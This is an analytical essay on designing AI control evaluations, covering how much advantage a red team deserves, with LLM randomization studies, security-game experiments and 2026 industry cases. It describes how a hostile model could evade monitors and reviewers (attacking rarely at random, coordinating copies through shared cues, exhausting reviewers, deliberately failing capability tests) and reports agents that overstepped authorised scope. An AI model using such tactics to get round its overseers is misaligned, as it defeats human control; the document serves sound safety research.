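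Foster also measured how often two separate replies to the same prompt agreed. Without the tool, Row's choices at *k* = 8 matched 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. Copies of a model are thus very consistent when they all need to do the same thing, as the evidence on focal points suggests. But they lack a way to act differently from each other while keeping to an overall rate. With the tool, copies of Haiku, Luna and Nemotron matched about half the time, as they should.

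### From "cannot do it now" to "need not be assumed"

The results so far suggest that a stateless model without tools could not carry out a random strategy unaided, even if it worked out the right one. Before denying its red team this ability on these grounds, a blue team should consider which attacks need randomness. A model that attacks only when it sees an unusually good opportunity will attack rarely without drawing random numbers. Copies of the model would follow the same rule but act differently because their tasks differ. Foster's tests and Yang and Zhang's show little about how well a model could recognise such an opportunity, so a poor score on them is not evidence that the model couldn't carry out this kind of attack.

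For attacks that do need randomness, the most immediate problem with the inference is access to tools. Once Foster's models had a random number, their choices went from not reflecting the odds to matching them almost exactly. Any model that can run code can produce a random number, and Yang and Zhang report (without showing the data) that Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the right proportions when asked to use code. A finding that a model cannot randomise therefore applies only to deployments where it has no such tool, and many jobs for which a developer would want a control protocol, such as writing software, involve running code.

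New models may also differ from the ones researchers tested. Jang and colleagues asked several models for a random whole number from 1 to 100. GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls and used only 15 different numbers. The newer GPT-5.4 was much less predictable, though still far from uniform. It gave its most common answer, 73, in 11% of calls and used 59 different numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time. Newer models are not reliably better at choosing randomly, and instruction tuning tends to make answers more predictable, but a blue team can't assume that the next model will be as limited as the current one.

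A developer might even remove the limitation by accident. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues trained 12 models on requests for random numbers from various distributions in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026). The typical error fell by a factor of two to four on kinds of distribution absent from the training data, and one of their two methods needed only 189 training steps. The models' answers to open-ended requests, such as naming a random city, also became more varied. Developers have commercial reasons to want more varied answers, so they might train for this without considering how it affects a control evaluation.

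A test can also miss an ability because the testers didn't find a way to bring it out, which researchers call weak elicitation. Jang and colleagues tried seven revised prompts on GPT-4o, and the best reduced its average error only from 0.52 to 0.43. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, got the same model much closer to the requested odds by changing only the prompt. Across five models and five tests, their prompt improved the results in 24 of 25 cases, and two of the models came close to a real random number generator. Small models may not benefit.

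A deployed model would not necessarily find such a prompt for itself. Foster's models failed even though they could reason at length before answering. A model's performance without help is closer to the position of a stateless model in deployment, but its performance with a good prompt is the safer guide to what it might do if it happened to reason differently or had seen a useful method in its training data.

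Finally, a model may fail on purpose, as in the experiments that Bengio and colleagues describe. A hostile model that understood why someone was asking it to choose an option with 1% probability would have a reason to do badly, and it would need no skill to pretend that it couldn't randomise.

Deliberate failure is unlikely to explain these results. The same pattern appears in models from many developers, including small models, and in prompts that mention no consequences for a high score. It also grows with each stage of training in OLMo-2, which fits a side effect of training better than a decision to underperform. These reasons apply only to the models tested. Evaluators would have to rule out deliberate failure again for a more capable model, and a low score on the same test could not do that. Training the model directly on the task, as Baldelli and colleagues did, would make it harder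 to fail on purpose, but poor performance after training still would not prove that the model lacked the ability.

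## The argument that excessive conservatism makes safeguards uncompetitive

When evaluators cannot rule out that a model has some ability, the easy course is to give it to the red team. The trouble is that somebody has to pay for the safeguards that result, and a developer who finds the bill too high may go without. The argument has four premises:

1. Developers adjust their safeguards until they pass the test.
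2. Holding off a stronger red team takes more review, more delay or a loss of usefulness.
3. Developers weigh that cost against what their rivals are doing.
4. Past some point, developers weaken the safeguards or drop them.

If all four are true, a harsher test can make each protected deployment safer but still raise total risk, because fewer deployments are protected.

### How many developers have to stay

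To illustrate how large this effect could be, suppose a deployment with no safeguards has a 10% chance of a serious failure. Moderate safeguards cut the risk to 2%, and 95% of developers adopt them. Strict safeguards cut it to 0.5% but cost more.

With moderate safeguards on offer, the average risk is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 10%, or 2.4%. If a share *a* of developers adopts the strict ones and the rest use nothing, the average risk in percent is

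0.5*a* + 10(1 − *a*) = 10 − 9.5*a*

This is below 2.4 only if *a* is more than 80%. Of every 100 developers, 95 would accept moderate safeguards. Strict safeguards are four times as good as moderate ones in any one deployment, but they are worse overall if they drive away more than 15 of those 95 developers.

The threshold is so high because the moderate safeguards already remove 8 of the 9.5 percentage points of risk that the strict ones would. If moderate safeguards left a risk of 6%, the average risk would be 6.2%, and strict safeguards would do better if more than 40% of developers adopted them. The argument is therefore strongest when moderate safeguards work well.

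What developers do when they refuse the strict safeguards also matters. In the last column below, they fall back on moderate ones, apart from 5% who use no safeguards regardless.

| Share adopting strict safeguards | Average risk if the rest use none | Average risk if most of the rest use moderate ones |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.98% | 0.98% |
| 80% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| 60% | 4.3% | 1.5% |
| 40% | 6.2% | 1.8% |

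If developers fall back in this way, offering strict safeguards never makes things worse. The argument holds only if many developers would go straight from strict safeguards to none.

### Whether developers build to the test

A developer could respond to a failed control evaluation by keeping its safeguards unchanged and publishing the result with an explanation. It could do so because losing to an over-strong red team is, by Kaur's measure, only weak evidence against the safeguards.

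Companies often can't reason this way, because they set thresholds in advance so that nobody can argue with an inconvenient result later. A board or regulator that hears of a failed test will ask what the developer changed. The upper-bound argument also leaves little room for a lenient interpretation of a failed test. If the upper bound on the danger is too high, the developer can lower it only by improving the safeguards or weakening the red team.

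A weaker red team is the cheaper of the two, and it poses a harder problem for the first premise. A developer could shorten the search or hire less able people and then report a pass, and outsiders would struggle to notice. The safeguards would cost no more than before, but a pass would be weaker evidence that they work. Outside control over the rules would help, though it would also make the first premise more accurate.

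### What a stronger red team costs

Suppose reviewers recognise sabotage whenever they see it, and the developer wants a 95% chance of catching an attack. If the attack needs *n* bad outputs and reviewers read a random share *r* of all outputs, the chance that they miss every bad one is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. They therefore have to read a share of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Bad outputs the attack needs | Share of outputs reviewers must read |
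|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 1 | 95% |

If a long search lets the red team replace a twenty-output attack with a two-output attack, reviewers must read more than five times as much. The extra review is justified if the deployed model would have found the same attack. Otherwise, about four-fifths of the review guards against an attack that only the red team could devise.

Giving the red team an affordance doesn't always make safeguards more burdensome. In the two-site example, telling a capable attacker the odds did not leave the defender worse off. Anyone who uses the competitiveness argument against generous tests should therefore specify which affordance makes the safeguards too burdensome.

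But that result assumes an attacker who always finds the best reply, and researchers have measured with human players what the assumption can cost.

### Guarding against a perfect attacker

Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) based the game in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* on the security of Los Angeles International Airport, which has eight terminals. Three pirates guarded eight doors, and a player chose one door to rob. The player received the door's reward if no pirate was there and its penalty otherwise. The pirates had their own reward and penalty for each door. Rewards were between 1 and 10 points, and penalties were between −1 and −10.

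The players were engineering students at the University of Southern California. They started with $8, gained or lost 15 cents a point, and earned $13.09 on average. In the main experiment, 178 students played 14 games each, with 40 students for each version. Pita and colleagues used four sets of payoffs and four levels of information: players knew nothing about the pirates' habits, watched them for 5 rounds, watched them for 20 rounds, or saw the exact odds of meeting a pirate at each door.

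The main methods for choosing the pirates' odds were these:

- **DOBSS**, which the airport was using, computes the best plan against a perfect attacker. This attacker knows the odds, always takes the most profitable door, and settles any tie in the defender's favour.
- **MAXIMIN** makes the defender's worst outcome as good as possible, whichever door the attacker picks.
- **COBRA**, the new method, allows for an attacker who may take any door within 2.5 points of the best one. It can also allow for people's tendency to assume that guards are spread evenly.

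With the first set of payoffs and the exact odds displayed, a version of COBRA scored −0.33 on average and DOBSS scored −2.19. Most scores were negative because three pirates can't cover eight doors. The table lists the defender's expected score at four of the doors.

| Door | Attacker's reward and penalty | DOBSS | MAXIMIN | COBRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −2 | −5.00 | −1.63 | −5.00 |
| 4 | 6, −3 | −1.38 | −1.63 | −0.30 |
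| 7 | 10, −4 | 0.39 | −1.63 | −0.30 |
| 8 | 3, −3 | −4.57 | −1.63 | −3.32 |

Under the DOBSS plan, six of the eight doors were worth about 1.4 points each to the attacker, but the defender could expect 0.39 points at door 7 and −4.57 at door 8. The plan relied on the attacker choosing door 7, and only 12.5% of the students did. The others gave up almost nothing by choosing other doors.

DOBSS assumes a perfect attacker, which amounts to a precise prediction of what the attacker will do, and it left the defender exposed when that prediction was wrong. Its failure therefore did not come from excess caution. MAXIMIN, which does not rely on a prediction, could not have scored below −1.63.

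MAXIMIN is the better illustration of over-conservatism. It kept a pirate at door 1 56% of the time, although an attacker could win only 1 point there and risked losing 2. That left fewer pirates for the doors people wanted to rob, so the defender's expected score was −1.63 at most doors and no better than −1 at any. COBRA left door 1 unguarded, and 95% of students chose one of the five doors where its expected score was −0.30.

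COBRA's advantage depends on what attackers want. If more than about 28% of them had gone to door 1 and the rest to the doors in the middle of the table, COBRA would have done worse than MAXIMIN.

With the third set of payoffs, when students could see the exact odds, DOBSS beat every other method, including COBRA, by a statistically significant margin. Pita and colleagues then changed one of COBRA's settings and tested it on 40 new students, and it scored −1.35 against −1.5 for DOBSS. A gap that small could be partly due to luck in choosing the setting.

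The fourth set of payoffs is the closest to a control evaluation because it made the game zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, DOBSS and MAXIMIN give the same plan, and an attacker's mistakes can only help the defender. When the students saw the exact odds, none of the alternatives did better than this plan, so the defender lost nothing by assuming a perfect attacker, as the theory predicts.

But when students had watched only five rounds, COBRA did significantly better even in the zero-sum game. This matters for a stateless model, which can't watch its safeguards at all. Assuming the attacker is ignorant can greatly improve the defender's score. With the second set of payoffs and players who had seen nothing, COBRA's allowance for the even-spread habit raised the average score from −1.46 to 0.70 by placing the three pirates permanently at the three doors with the biggest prizes. An attacker who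 knew this could have walked through door 2 every time, and the defender would have lost 10 points each time.

### Attackers who are usually right

COBRA divides targets sharply into those an attacker might choose and those it won't. Later methods replaced this line with quantal response, a model in which people choose better options more often but not always. If *U* is a target's expected value to the attacker, the chance of attacking it is proportional to

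e^(λ*U*)

At λ = 0 the attacker chooses targets at random, and as λ grows the attacker comes closer to always choosing the best one. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, estimated λ at 0.55 for people they recruited online. At that value, a target worth one point more to the attacker attracts about 1.7 times as many attacks.

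They then tested plans based on this model in a similar game with eight gates and three guards, using seven sets of payoffs. At least 80 people played each version, and all of them saw the odds. The quantal-response plans beat MAXIMIN for all seven sets, beat DOBSS for six and beat COBRA for five, all with statistical significance.

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, found that trained attackers were better than online workers but still far from perfect. They tested 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit on 22 sets of payoffs. The experts' λ was 0.91, compared with 0.77 for online workers. A revised quantal-response plan, with settings learned from online workers, scored higher than DOBSS for all 22 sets, and the difference was statistically significant for 19.

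These results support the second premise for human attackers, but they transfer poorly to AI. Players had to compare eight gambles, probably by rough judgment. A language model that can reason before it answers can calculate the expected value of each gamble and choose the best one. This requires no randomising, so the trouble Foster's models had with it would not help the defender here. The experiments measure how much a defender loses by assuming a perfect attacker when the attacker is a fallible person. They give little reason to think a capable model would make the same mistakes when given the odds.

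### When a rival sets the price

The third premise has unusually direct support. The AI developer Anthropic used to pledge that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but a new version of its policy, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. According to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) and *The end of voluntary pauses* (Transformer, 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

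This case is extreme, though, because a company loses the whole value of a new model for as long as a pause lasts, but only some of that value under a control protocol. A company that refuses to pause might well accept a control protocol.

Safeguards might also attract customers. A bank that lets a model edit its software has good reason to prefer a supplier whose model can't sabotage that software, and might accept slower service in return. But while the bank can see the price and the delay, it can't tell whether the chance of sabotage is 2% or 0.5%. The developer will find it hard to charge more for the lower risk unless someone the bank trusts can certify it.

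If a law required every company to use the same safeguards, those safeguards would mostly stop being a competitive disadvantage. The nearest recent step is an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Because the accord is voluntary, a company that finds its safeguards too expensive can still cut them.

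### Whether developers drop what costs too much

OpenAI's recent conduct counts against the fourth premise. In September 2026 it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model planned for October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) relayed that the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users authorised when OpenAI tested it. A company that put competition first would have been tempted to lower its standard and release the model.

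The delay was easier to accept because OpenAI had begun rolling out the earlier GPT-6 Astra that same month, so it still had a strong product to sell. It had also seen the consequences of a failure in July, when its agents likely attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as OpenAI acknowledged in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

The reported problem was also the model's own behaviour. Managers can more easily dismiss a result as unrealistic when it comes from a red team with advantages that the model may lack. The shelving therefore shows that a developer will make a large sacrifice to avoid a danger it believes in. It doesn't necessarily show that the developer would do the same when the danger depends on generous rules for the red team.

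Anthropic has also acted more cautiously than one might expect from its change of policy. In August 2026, six months after dropping its pledge to pause, it paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The argument predicts that companies will abandon control protocols because tests are too harsh, but this happened in neither case. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because a company that did so would have little reason to announce it. On balance, the decisions of 2026 support the third premise more than the fourth.

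A developer who rejects strict safeguards seems more likely to keep moderate ones than to go without any, and in the adoption example this would remove the whole problem. But a pass-or-fail test gives no credit for moderate safeguards, so a developer who is going to fail anyway spends the least by having none, unless its customers, insurers or staff want some protection. The danger of a harsh test therefore comes partly from the pass mark, and a test that reported how much risk each level of safeguards removes would do less damage even with the same red team.

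### The case for a harsh test

An unprotected deployment can fail irreversibly too, so the fact that a single failure may be irreversible is not a decisive reason for strictness, though many people treat it as one. Suppose there are 20 developers and a failure at any one of them is a disaster for everybody, so what matters is the chance of at least one failure. With the earlier risks, and assuming that failures are independent, strict safeguards do better if slightly more than 80% of developers adopt them, so the threshold barely changes.

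Irreversibility matters more because nobody can learn from the first mistake. The example treats the 2% risk under moderate safeguards as known, but in practice it would be estimated from a test. Suppose the test was lenient, and the true figure is equally likely to be 2% or 8%. The expected risk in a deployment with moderate safeguards is then 5%, and the overall average is 5.25%. Strict safeguards now do better even if only half of developers adopt them. If failures were small and frequent, developers would soon discover which figure was right and could add safeguards, but they may never get that chance if failures are irreversible.

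A lenient test can also leave a company worse off than no test. If the company wrongly believes the risk is only 2% because of the test, it may give the model access to more systems than it would have otherwise.

The experiments with human attackers give a warning of this kind. In *Toward Addressing Human Behavior with Observational Uncertainty in Security Games*, Pita, Yang and colleagues (2011) estimated λ from the choices of 33 people who had seen only five rounds of guarding. Without allowing for the even-spread habit, they got an estimate of 0.12, which describes an attacker who chooses almost at random. For one set of payoffs, the resulting plan guarded gate 4, which held a prize of 9 points, only 15% of the time. Half of the next 18 players chose that gate. An earlier plan with λ at 0.76 had guarded it 44% of the time.

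The differences in average score between the plans in that study were not statistically significant, so the study is a weak basis for ranking them. It does show how a measurement made in good faith can lead to the wrong safeguards. The 33 players had looked weak on average across several games, and the plan then gave new players an opportunity that did not take great skill to spot.

Poorly guarded targets can attract attackers even when they seem to offer little. In one of the games that Yang and colleagues ran, a target offered the attacker a reward of 1 and a penalty of −10. COBRA left it almost unguarded, and about 10% of players attacked it anyway, each time losing the defender up to 6 points. MAXIMIN generally had the best worst case of all the methods, because it didn't depend on knowing what attackers wanted. That protection is worth giving up some performance for when the attacker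 is a model whose goals nobody knows. The loss in performance may also be smaller than it looks. In *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, Pita, John and colleagues tested a partly hedged plan that did at least as well as quantal response in 98 of 104 settings.

The remaining reason for strictness is that models' abilities grow. Safeguards that are excessive for this year's model may be about right for the next one. A developer can test each new model and add safeguards as needed, but hiring and training reviewers takes months, and a new model may be ready sooner. Some margin over the current model's ability is therefore sensible, and it should be larger when abilities are rising faster or the developer needs longer to respond.

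## Matching the red team's advantages to measured ability

A blue team that wants a limited margin over the model's ability can decide on each red-team affordance separately. It grants an affordance if the model has the matching ability, or may acquire it before the blue team could respond. Otherwise it withdraws the affordance and records the conditions for restoring it.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tests the security of power plants on a similar principle. According to *Nuclear Power*, testimony from the Government Accountability Office, the commission sets a "design basis threat" that specifies the number, training, weapons and tactics of the attackers a plant must be ready for. Mock attackers then test the plant against that threat, so a plant can pass even if it could not withstand an army. The commission revised the threat in April 2003 in response to the attacks of 11 September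 2001.

### What would justify withdrawing each affordance

Blue teams will seldom have much reason to deny the red team full knowledge of the safeguards, since a protocol with well-chosen randomization loses little when a capable attacker knows the probabilities. The main exception is a safeguard that relies on surprise, such as a decoy file. Before withholding the decoy's identity from the red team, the blue team has to show that the model can't distinguish the decoy from real files.

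The blue team can start by checking that neither the training data nor any file the model can open describes the decoy. It can then show the model 200 folders of 20 files, each with one decoy, and ask it to identify the decoy. Guessing would be right about 10 times. If the model is right 30 times, it can partly recognise decoys, and the red team should get at least that much help recognising them. Before this test, the blue team should train a copy of the model on folders where the team reveals the decoy, because a model that has practised will miss fewer clues and find it harder to hide what it notices.

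The blue team should withhold only the identity of the decoy from the red team, which can still know that decoys exist. The red team should be told the decoy's identity again if someone publishes the protocol, if the developer trains a new model on data that might mention it, or if the model gains a search tool that could find it.

To test how much a shared plan helps, the blue team can run the same attack with and without a script. Suppose the attack needs one copy to plant the first half of a flaw and another to plant the second half. Pairs with a script succeed in 30% of trials, while pairs given only the same goal and description of their situation succeed in 2%, mostly because both copies plant the same half. The blue team could then withdraw the individual scripts and let the red team write a single instruction that every copy receives. This would still give the copies a strategy, which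 leaves some margin, but it would not assign them different roles.

Any information that distinguishes the copies can restore part of this ability. If every task has a number, for example, the copies may all choose the rule that odd-numbered tasks get the first half. The trial without a script should therefore include whatever task numbers, dates and names the copies would see in deployment. A file of shared notes or a message channel would restore the whole affordance. A random-number tool would restore less, because no copy would see the numbers the others drew.

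Taking search away from the red team is riskier, because search also compensates for a red team that is less inventive than the model. The blue team can measure how well the model plans without rehearsal by giving it an unfamiliar protocol, letting it reason for as long as it could in deployment, and carrying out its first plan. The blue team then compares that plan with the red team's best strategy after different amounts of search. Suppose the red team succeeds in 1% of attempts after a day, 3% after a week and 15% after three months, and the model's first plan succeeds in 2%. The model then plans about as well as the red team does after a few days of search, so allowing the red team a month would leave a generous margin.

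If the model's plan beats the red team's best, no cap on the red team's search is justified, and the red team needs the model's help. The cap should also go up if the model gains a memory of earlier calls or more time to reason. Training can also justify a higher cap, because a developer that trains a model on software tasks under a similar monitor gives it practice, even if unintentionally.

### How much margin to leave

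Part of the margin has to cover how much the model's ability could grow after the test before the blue team can respond. If the blue team retests every three months and needs another five to hire and train reviewers, eight months could pass before the new reviewers start work. If the length of task that the model can plan doubles every four months, it could be planning tasks four times as long by then. The red team should get enough search to match a model with that longer planning range.

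The rest of the margin covers errors in the measurements. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission released on 10 July 2025, asks for an allowance of this kind. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers have to quantify a safety margin that accounts for gaps and limitations in their model evaluations. Stating a number lets other people dispute it, but doesn't settle how large the margin should be.

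Robust optimisation might offer a theory for setting the size of the red team's advantage. It is the branch of mathematics that looks for plans that still work when some of the estimates behind them are wrong. Plans that assume every estimate is as wrong as it could be perform much less well, so *The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) lets the planner choose how many wrong estimates to protect against at once, a number written Γ (gamma).

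Their method gives two guarantees. If no more than Γ of the quantities take their worst values and the rest match their estimates, the plan works, whichever ones they are. If more of them go wrong, the plan will still probably work, provided that the errors are independent and symmetric, meaning that each quantity is as likely to be above its estimate as below it by the same amount. To keep the chance of failure near 1% with *n* uncertain quantities, the planner needs a Γ of about

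1 + 2.33√*n*

With 200 quantities, this is about 34, or 17% of them. With 2,000, it is about 105, or 5%, because independent errors tend to cancel out more completely as their number grows.

Suppose reviewers must read 200 outputs, and each takes 10 minutes, give or take 2. Allowing for the worst case on every output requires 2,400 minutes. Allowing for it on only 34 outputs requires 2,000 + 34 × 2, or 2,068 minutes, and the reviewers will run over time in only about one batch in a hundred.

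But these odds assume that each output's review time is independent of the others. If a fault in the reviewers' software makes all 200 outputs slow to review or all 200 quick, with equal probability, there is a 50% chance that the reviewers will run over time. A hostile model could make them run over every time by making every output as tedious to read as possible. An adversary looks for ways to make failures coincide. For example, wording that fools a monitor once may fool every copy of that monitor.

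The first guarantee still holds because it doesn't depend on probability. If the protocol stops the model from slowing more than 34 reviews, 2,068 minutes are enough even if the model chooses which 34. A blue team can therefore plan for a limited number of simultaneous failures if it enforces the limit itself, for example by restricting how many files the model can change before a review, but it can't infer the limit from how rarely failures coincided when nobody was trying to cause them.

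A model is likely to gain the three abilities that match the red team's advantages together, so giving the red team only one or two of those advantages at a time is probably not enough. For example, a single notes file could let a model learn about its safeguards, coordinate with its copies and remember which attacks failed.

### Limiting the loss from a wrong prediction

Matching the red team to the model requires predicting what the model would do, and a plan based on that prediction can do badly even if the prediction is only slightly wrong, as in the airport game.

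*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in a cybersecurity game with two simulated networks, where a defender places decoys among machines with real, published vulnerabilities. The standard plan left five targets equally attractive to the attacker in one version and nine in the other, and assumed that the attacker would choose the one that hurt the defender least. If the attacker chose among them with equal probability, the defender would do about half a point worse than the plan predicted in the first version and about 17 points worse in the second. Plans that allowed for some randomness in the attacker's choice avoided most of this loss, even when they assumed the wrong amount of randomness. The attackers were also simulated, so the results don't show how real ones behave.

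MATCH, the partly hedged plan that Pita and colleagues tested against quantal response, still has the defender plan for the attacker's best choice, but it limits how much the defender can lose if the attacker chooses something else. That loss can be at most β (beta) times the value the attacker gives up by not making the best choice. With β = 1, if the attacker gives up 2 points, the defender can lose no more than 2. If the attacker gives up nothing, the defender must lose nothing, which avoids the problem with ties.

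Changing β moves the plan between two methods from the airport experiments. At β = 0, no departure may leave the defender worse off, and the plan gives the same worst-case guarantee as MAXIMIN. If β is very large, the limit has no effect, and MATCH becomes the standard plan against a perfect attacker. A defender can therefore increase protection against wrong predictions gradually, without estimating how often they will be wrong.

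Pita and colleagues tested MATCH in 104 settings with 363 people, who played 8,823 games. They kept β at 1 throughout. They chose 100 of the settings to range from ones where MATCH and the quantal-response plan were nearly the same to ones where they differed most. MATCH did significantly better in 42 of these and quantal response in 6, while the other 52 showed no significant difference.

One explanation was that the quantal-response plan used a poor estimate of λ, which describes how reliably attackers pick the better option. Pita and colleagues chose 15 of the 42 settings that MATCH had won and estimated λ separately for each, getting values from 0.01 to 1.39. In a retest with 41 people, MATCH still did significantly better in 8 settings, and there was no clear winner in the other 7. Some of MATCH's original wins in these settings may have been lucky, so it would probably have won fewer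 in a retest even without better estimates.

This left doubts about whether defenders gained anything by modelling human attackers. Nguyen, Pita and colleagues (2013) suggested in *Modeling Human Adversary Decision Making in Security Games* that the problem was the model's reliance on expected value, which people may not use to make decisions.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this idea in the study that included the Israeli intelligence unit. They replaced expected value with a weighted sum of the chance of meeting a guard, the reward and the penalty, and learned the weights from 33 people who had played ten games. A rise of 10 percentage points in the chance of meeting a guard deterred players about as much as losing 2.7 points of reward. The new model's predictions were consistent with people's choices in 51 of 100 earlier settings, compared with 8 for the old model.

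They then compared the revised plan with MATCH on 22 sets of payoffs. The table counts a win only if the difference was statistically significant.

| Players and version | Revised model wins | No clear winner | MATCH wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| The same, with an improved MATCH | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets | 8 | 11 | 3 |
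| The same, with weights relearned for 24 targets | 11 | 10 | 1 |

A good model of the attacker worked better than hedging. Its lead shrank when the players or the size of the game changed, but relearning the weights from 388 new choices restored it. When the players were online workers, the improved MATCH came closest to the attacker model's performance by using the new model of how people choose.

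These results favour prediction when the defender has plenty of data on the attacker it will face. A blue team has plenty of data on how a model behaves, but perhaps none on how it would behave if it were hostile and thought it could succeed. The blue team's situation is therefore closer to the one MATCH was made for.

MATCH can't be carried over directly, though, because its limit depends on how much the attacker loses by changing its choice, and nobody knows what a hostile model would value. In a zero-sum game the limit would have no effect, since the defender gains whatever the attacker loses. The blue team can still use the idea as a check after choosing a protocol. The team takes the attack its measurements predict, lists others that would serve a hostile model about as well, and sees whether any would do much more harm.

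### One figure or several

A developer can report a control evaluation as a single worst-case figure, a single realistic figure, or a set of results for red teams with different advantages. This choice can change which safeguards the developer deploys.

Suppose a developer has two protocols for the same job and will deploy one only if attacks on it succeed at most 5% of the time. Protocol A relies on random review, while Protocol B relies mainly on a fixed decoy. The success rates below are invented.

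| Red team's advantages | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond what the model has shown | 2% | 1% |
| Full knowledge | 3% | 9% |
| Full knowledge and a shared plan | 3% | 9% |
| The same, with a month of search | 4% | 10% |
| The same, with a year of search | 12% | 10% |

If the developer sees only the worst case (the bottom row), it deploys neither protocol. If it sees only the realistic case (the top row), it deploys B. If it sees the whole table, and its measurements indicate that the model plans far less well than the red team does with a month of search, it deploys A, because A stays well under the limit on every affordance, while B passes only if the model doesn't find out about the decoy.

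The table also shows the developer which abilities to watch. A would still pass if the model became able to share a plan, but a large improvement in planning would be a reason to test again. Both protocols fail in the bottom row, so a developer who saw only that row would have no reason to prefer A.

Averaging the rows would be a mistake. All copies of the model share the same training, so probably either all of them know about B's decoy or none do. If the developer thought there was a 40% chance that they knew, B's average success rate would be 0.4 × 9% + 0.6 × 1%, or 4.2%. That is under the limit, but the developer would be accepting a 40% chance that every deployment of B had a 9% success rate.

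Guessing at missing rows isn't safe either. When Rahman and colleagues varied how reliably their attacker chose the better target, the defender's best achievable score was lowest when the attacker was moderately reliable, and higher when it made no mistakes. Their game was not zero-sum. A red team that tries to do as much damage as possible should not produce this dip, but a model with some other aim might do the most harm at an intermediate level of reliability.

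Testing several levels costs more than testing one. Each level needs its own attack and fresh tasks, and the three affordances can be combined in eight ways before varying the amount of search. Figures near the limit also need large samples. If A's 4% came from 12 successes in 300 independent tasks, the true rate could be as high as 6.4% at the usual 95% confidence, which is above the 5% limit. The developer would need about 1,500 tasks to show that a measured 4% was below the limit. It can save money by testing the extreme rows lightly and spending most of its effort on the row that will determine the decision.

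### Who decides what the model can do

Measurements may understate the model's ability, either because the testers didn't find the right prompt or because the model held back. This matters most for search, since planning is a broad skill and testers can't know whether they have seen the model's best. It matters much less when the blue team withdraws an affordance because of how the deployment works. Whether a model can open a file or send a message to another copy depends on permissions that engineers can inspect without the model's cooperation. A blue team should therefore be more willing to withdraw an affordance when the model has no channel for it than when the model seems to lack the skill.

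The size of the margin is partly a matter of judgement, which is a fair criticism of graded tests. Worst-case tests also require judgement, since somebody has to decide how many people join the red team, how long they get and what success rate is acceptable. But a graded test involves more of these decisions, so a developer who wants to pass could have more opportunities to tilt the test in their favour.

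The nuclear industry had this problem when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised the threat that plants must defend against. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* found that the final version generally followed the recommendations of the commission's threat assessment staff on key points such as the number of attackers. But the commission's staff changed some recommendations after hearing from the industry, which had objected to including certain weapons. Officials attributed the changes to further analysis of intelligence. GAO concluded that the process made the changes appear to reflect what the industry considered reasonable and feasible to defend against, rather than the terrorist threat itself. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), GAO also thought the decisions were less transparent because they lacked criteria that others could review.

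The nuclear commission drew suspicion even though it was a public regulator, separate from the companies that ran the plants. A graded AI test could draw the same suspicion even if an outside body decides which advantages the red team loses. To prevent that, the body would also have to publish, before the red team starts, which measurements justify withdrawing each advantage and which results would restore it. Weapons secrecy gave the commission some excuse for not explaining itself, but a developer can usually publish its criteria without revealing where the decoys are.
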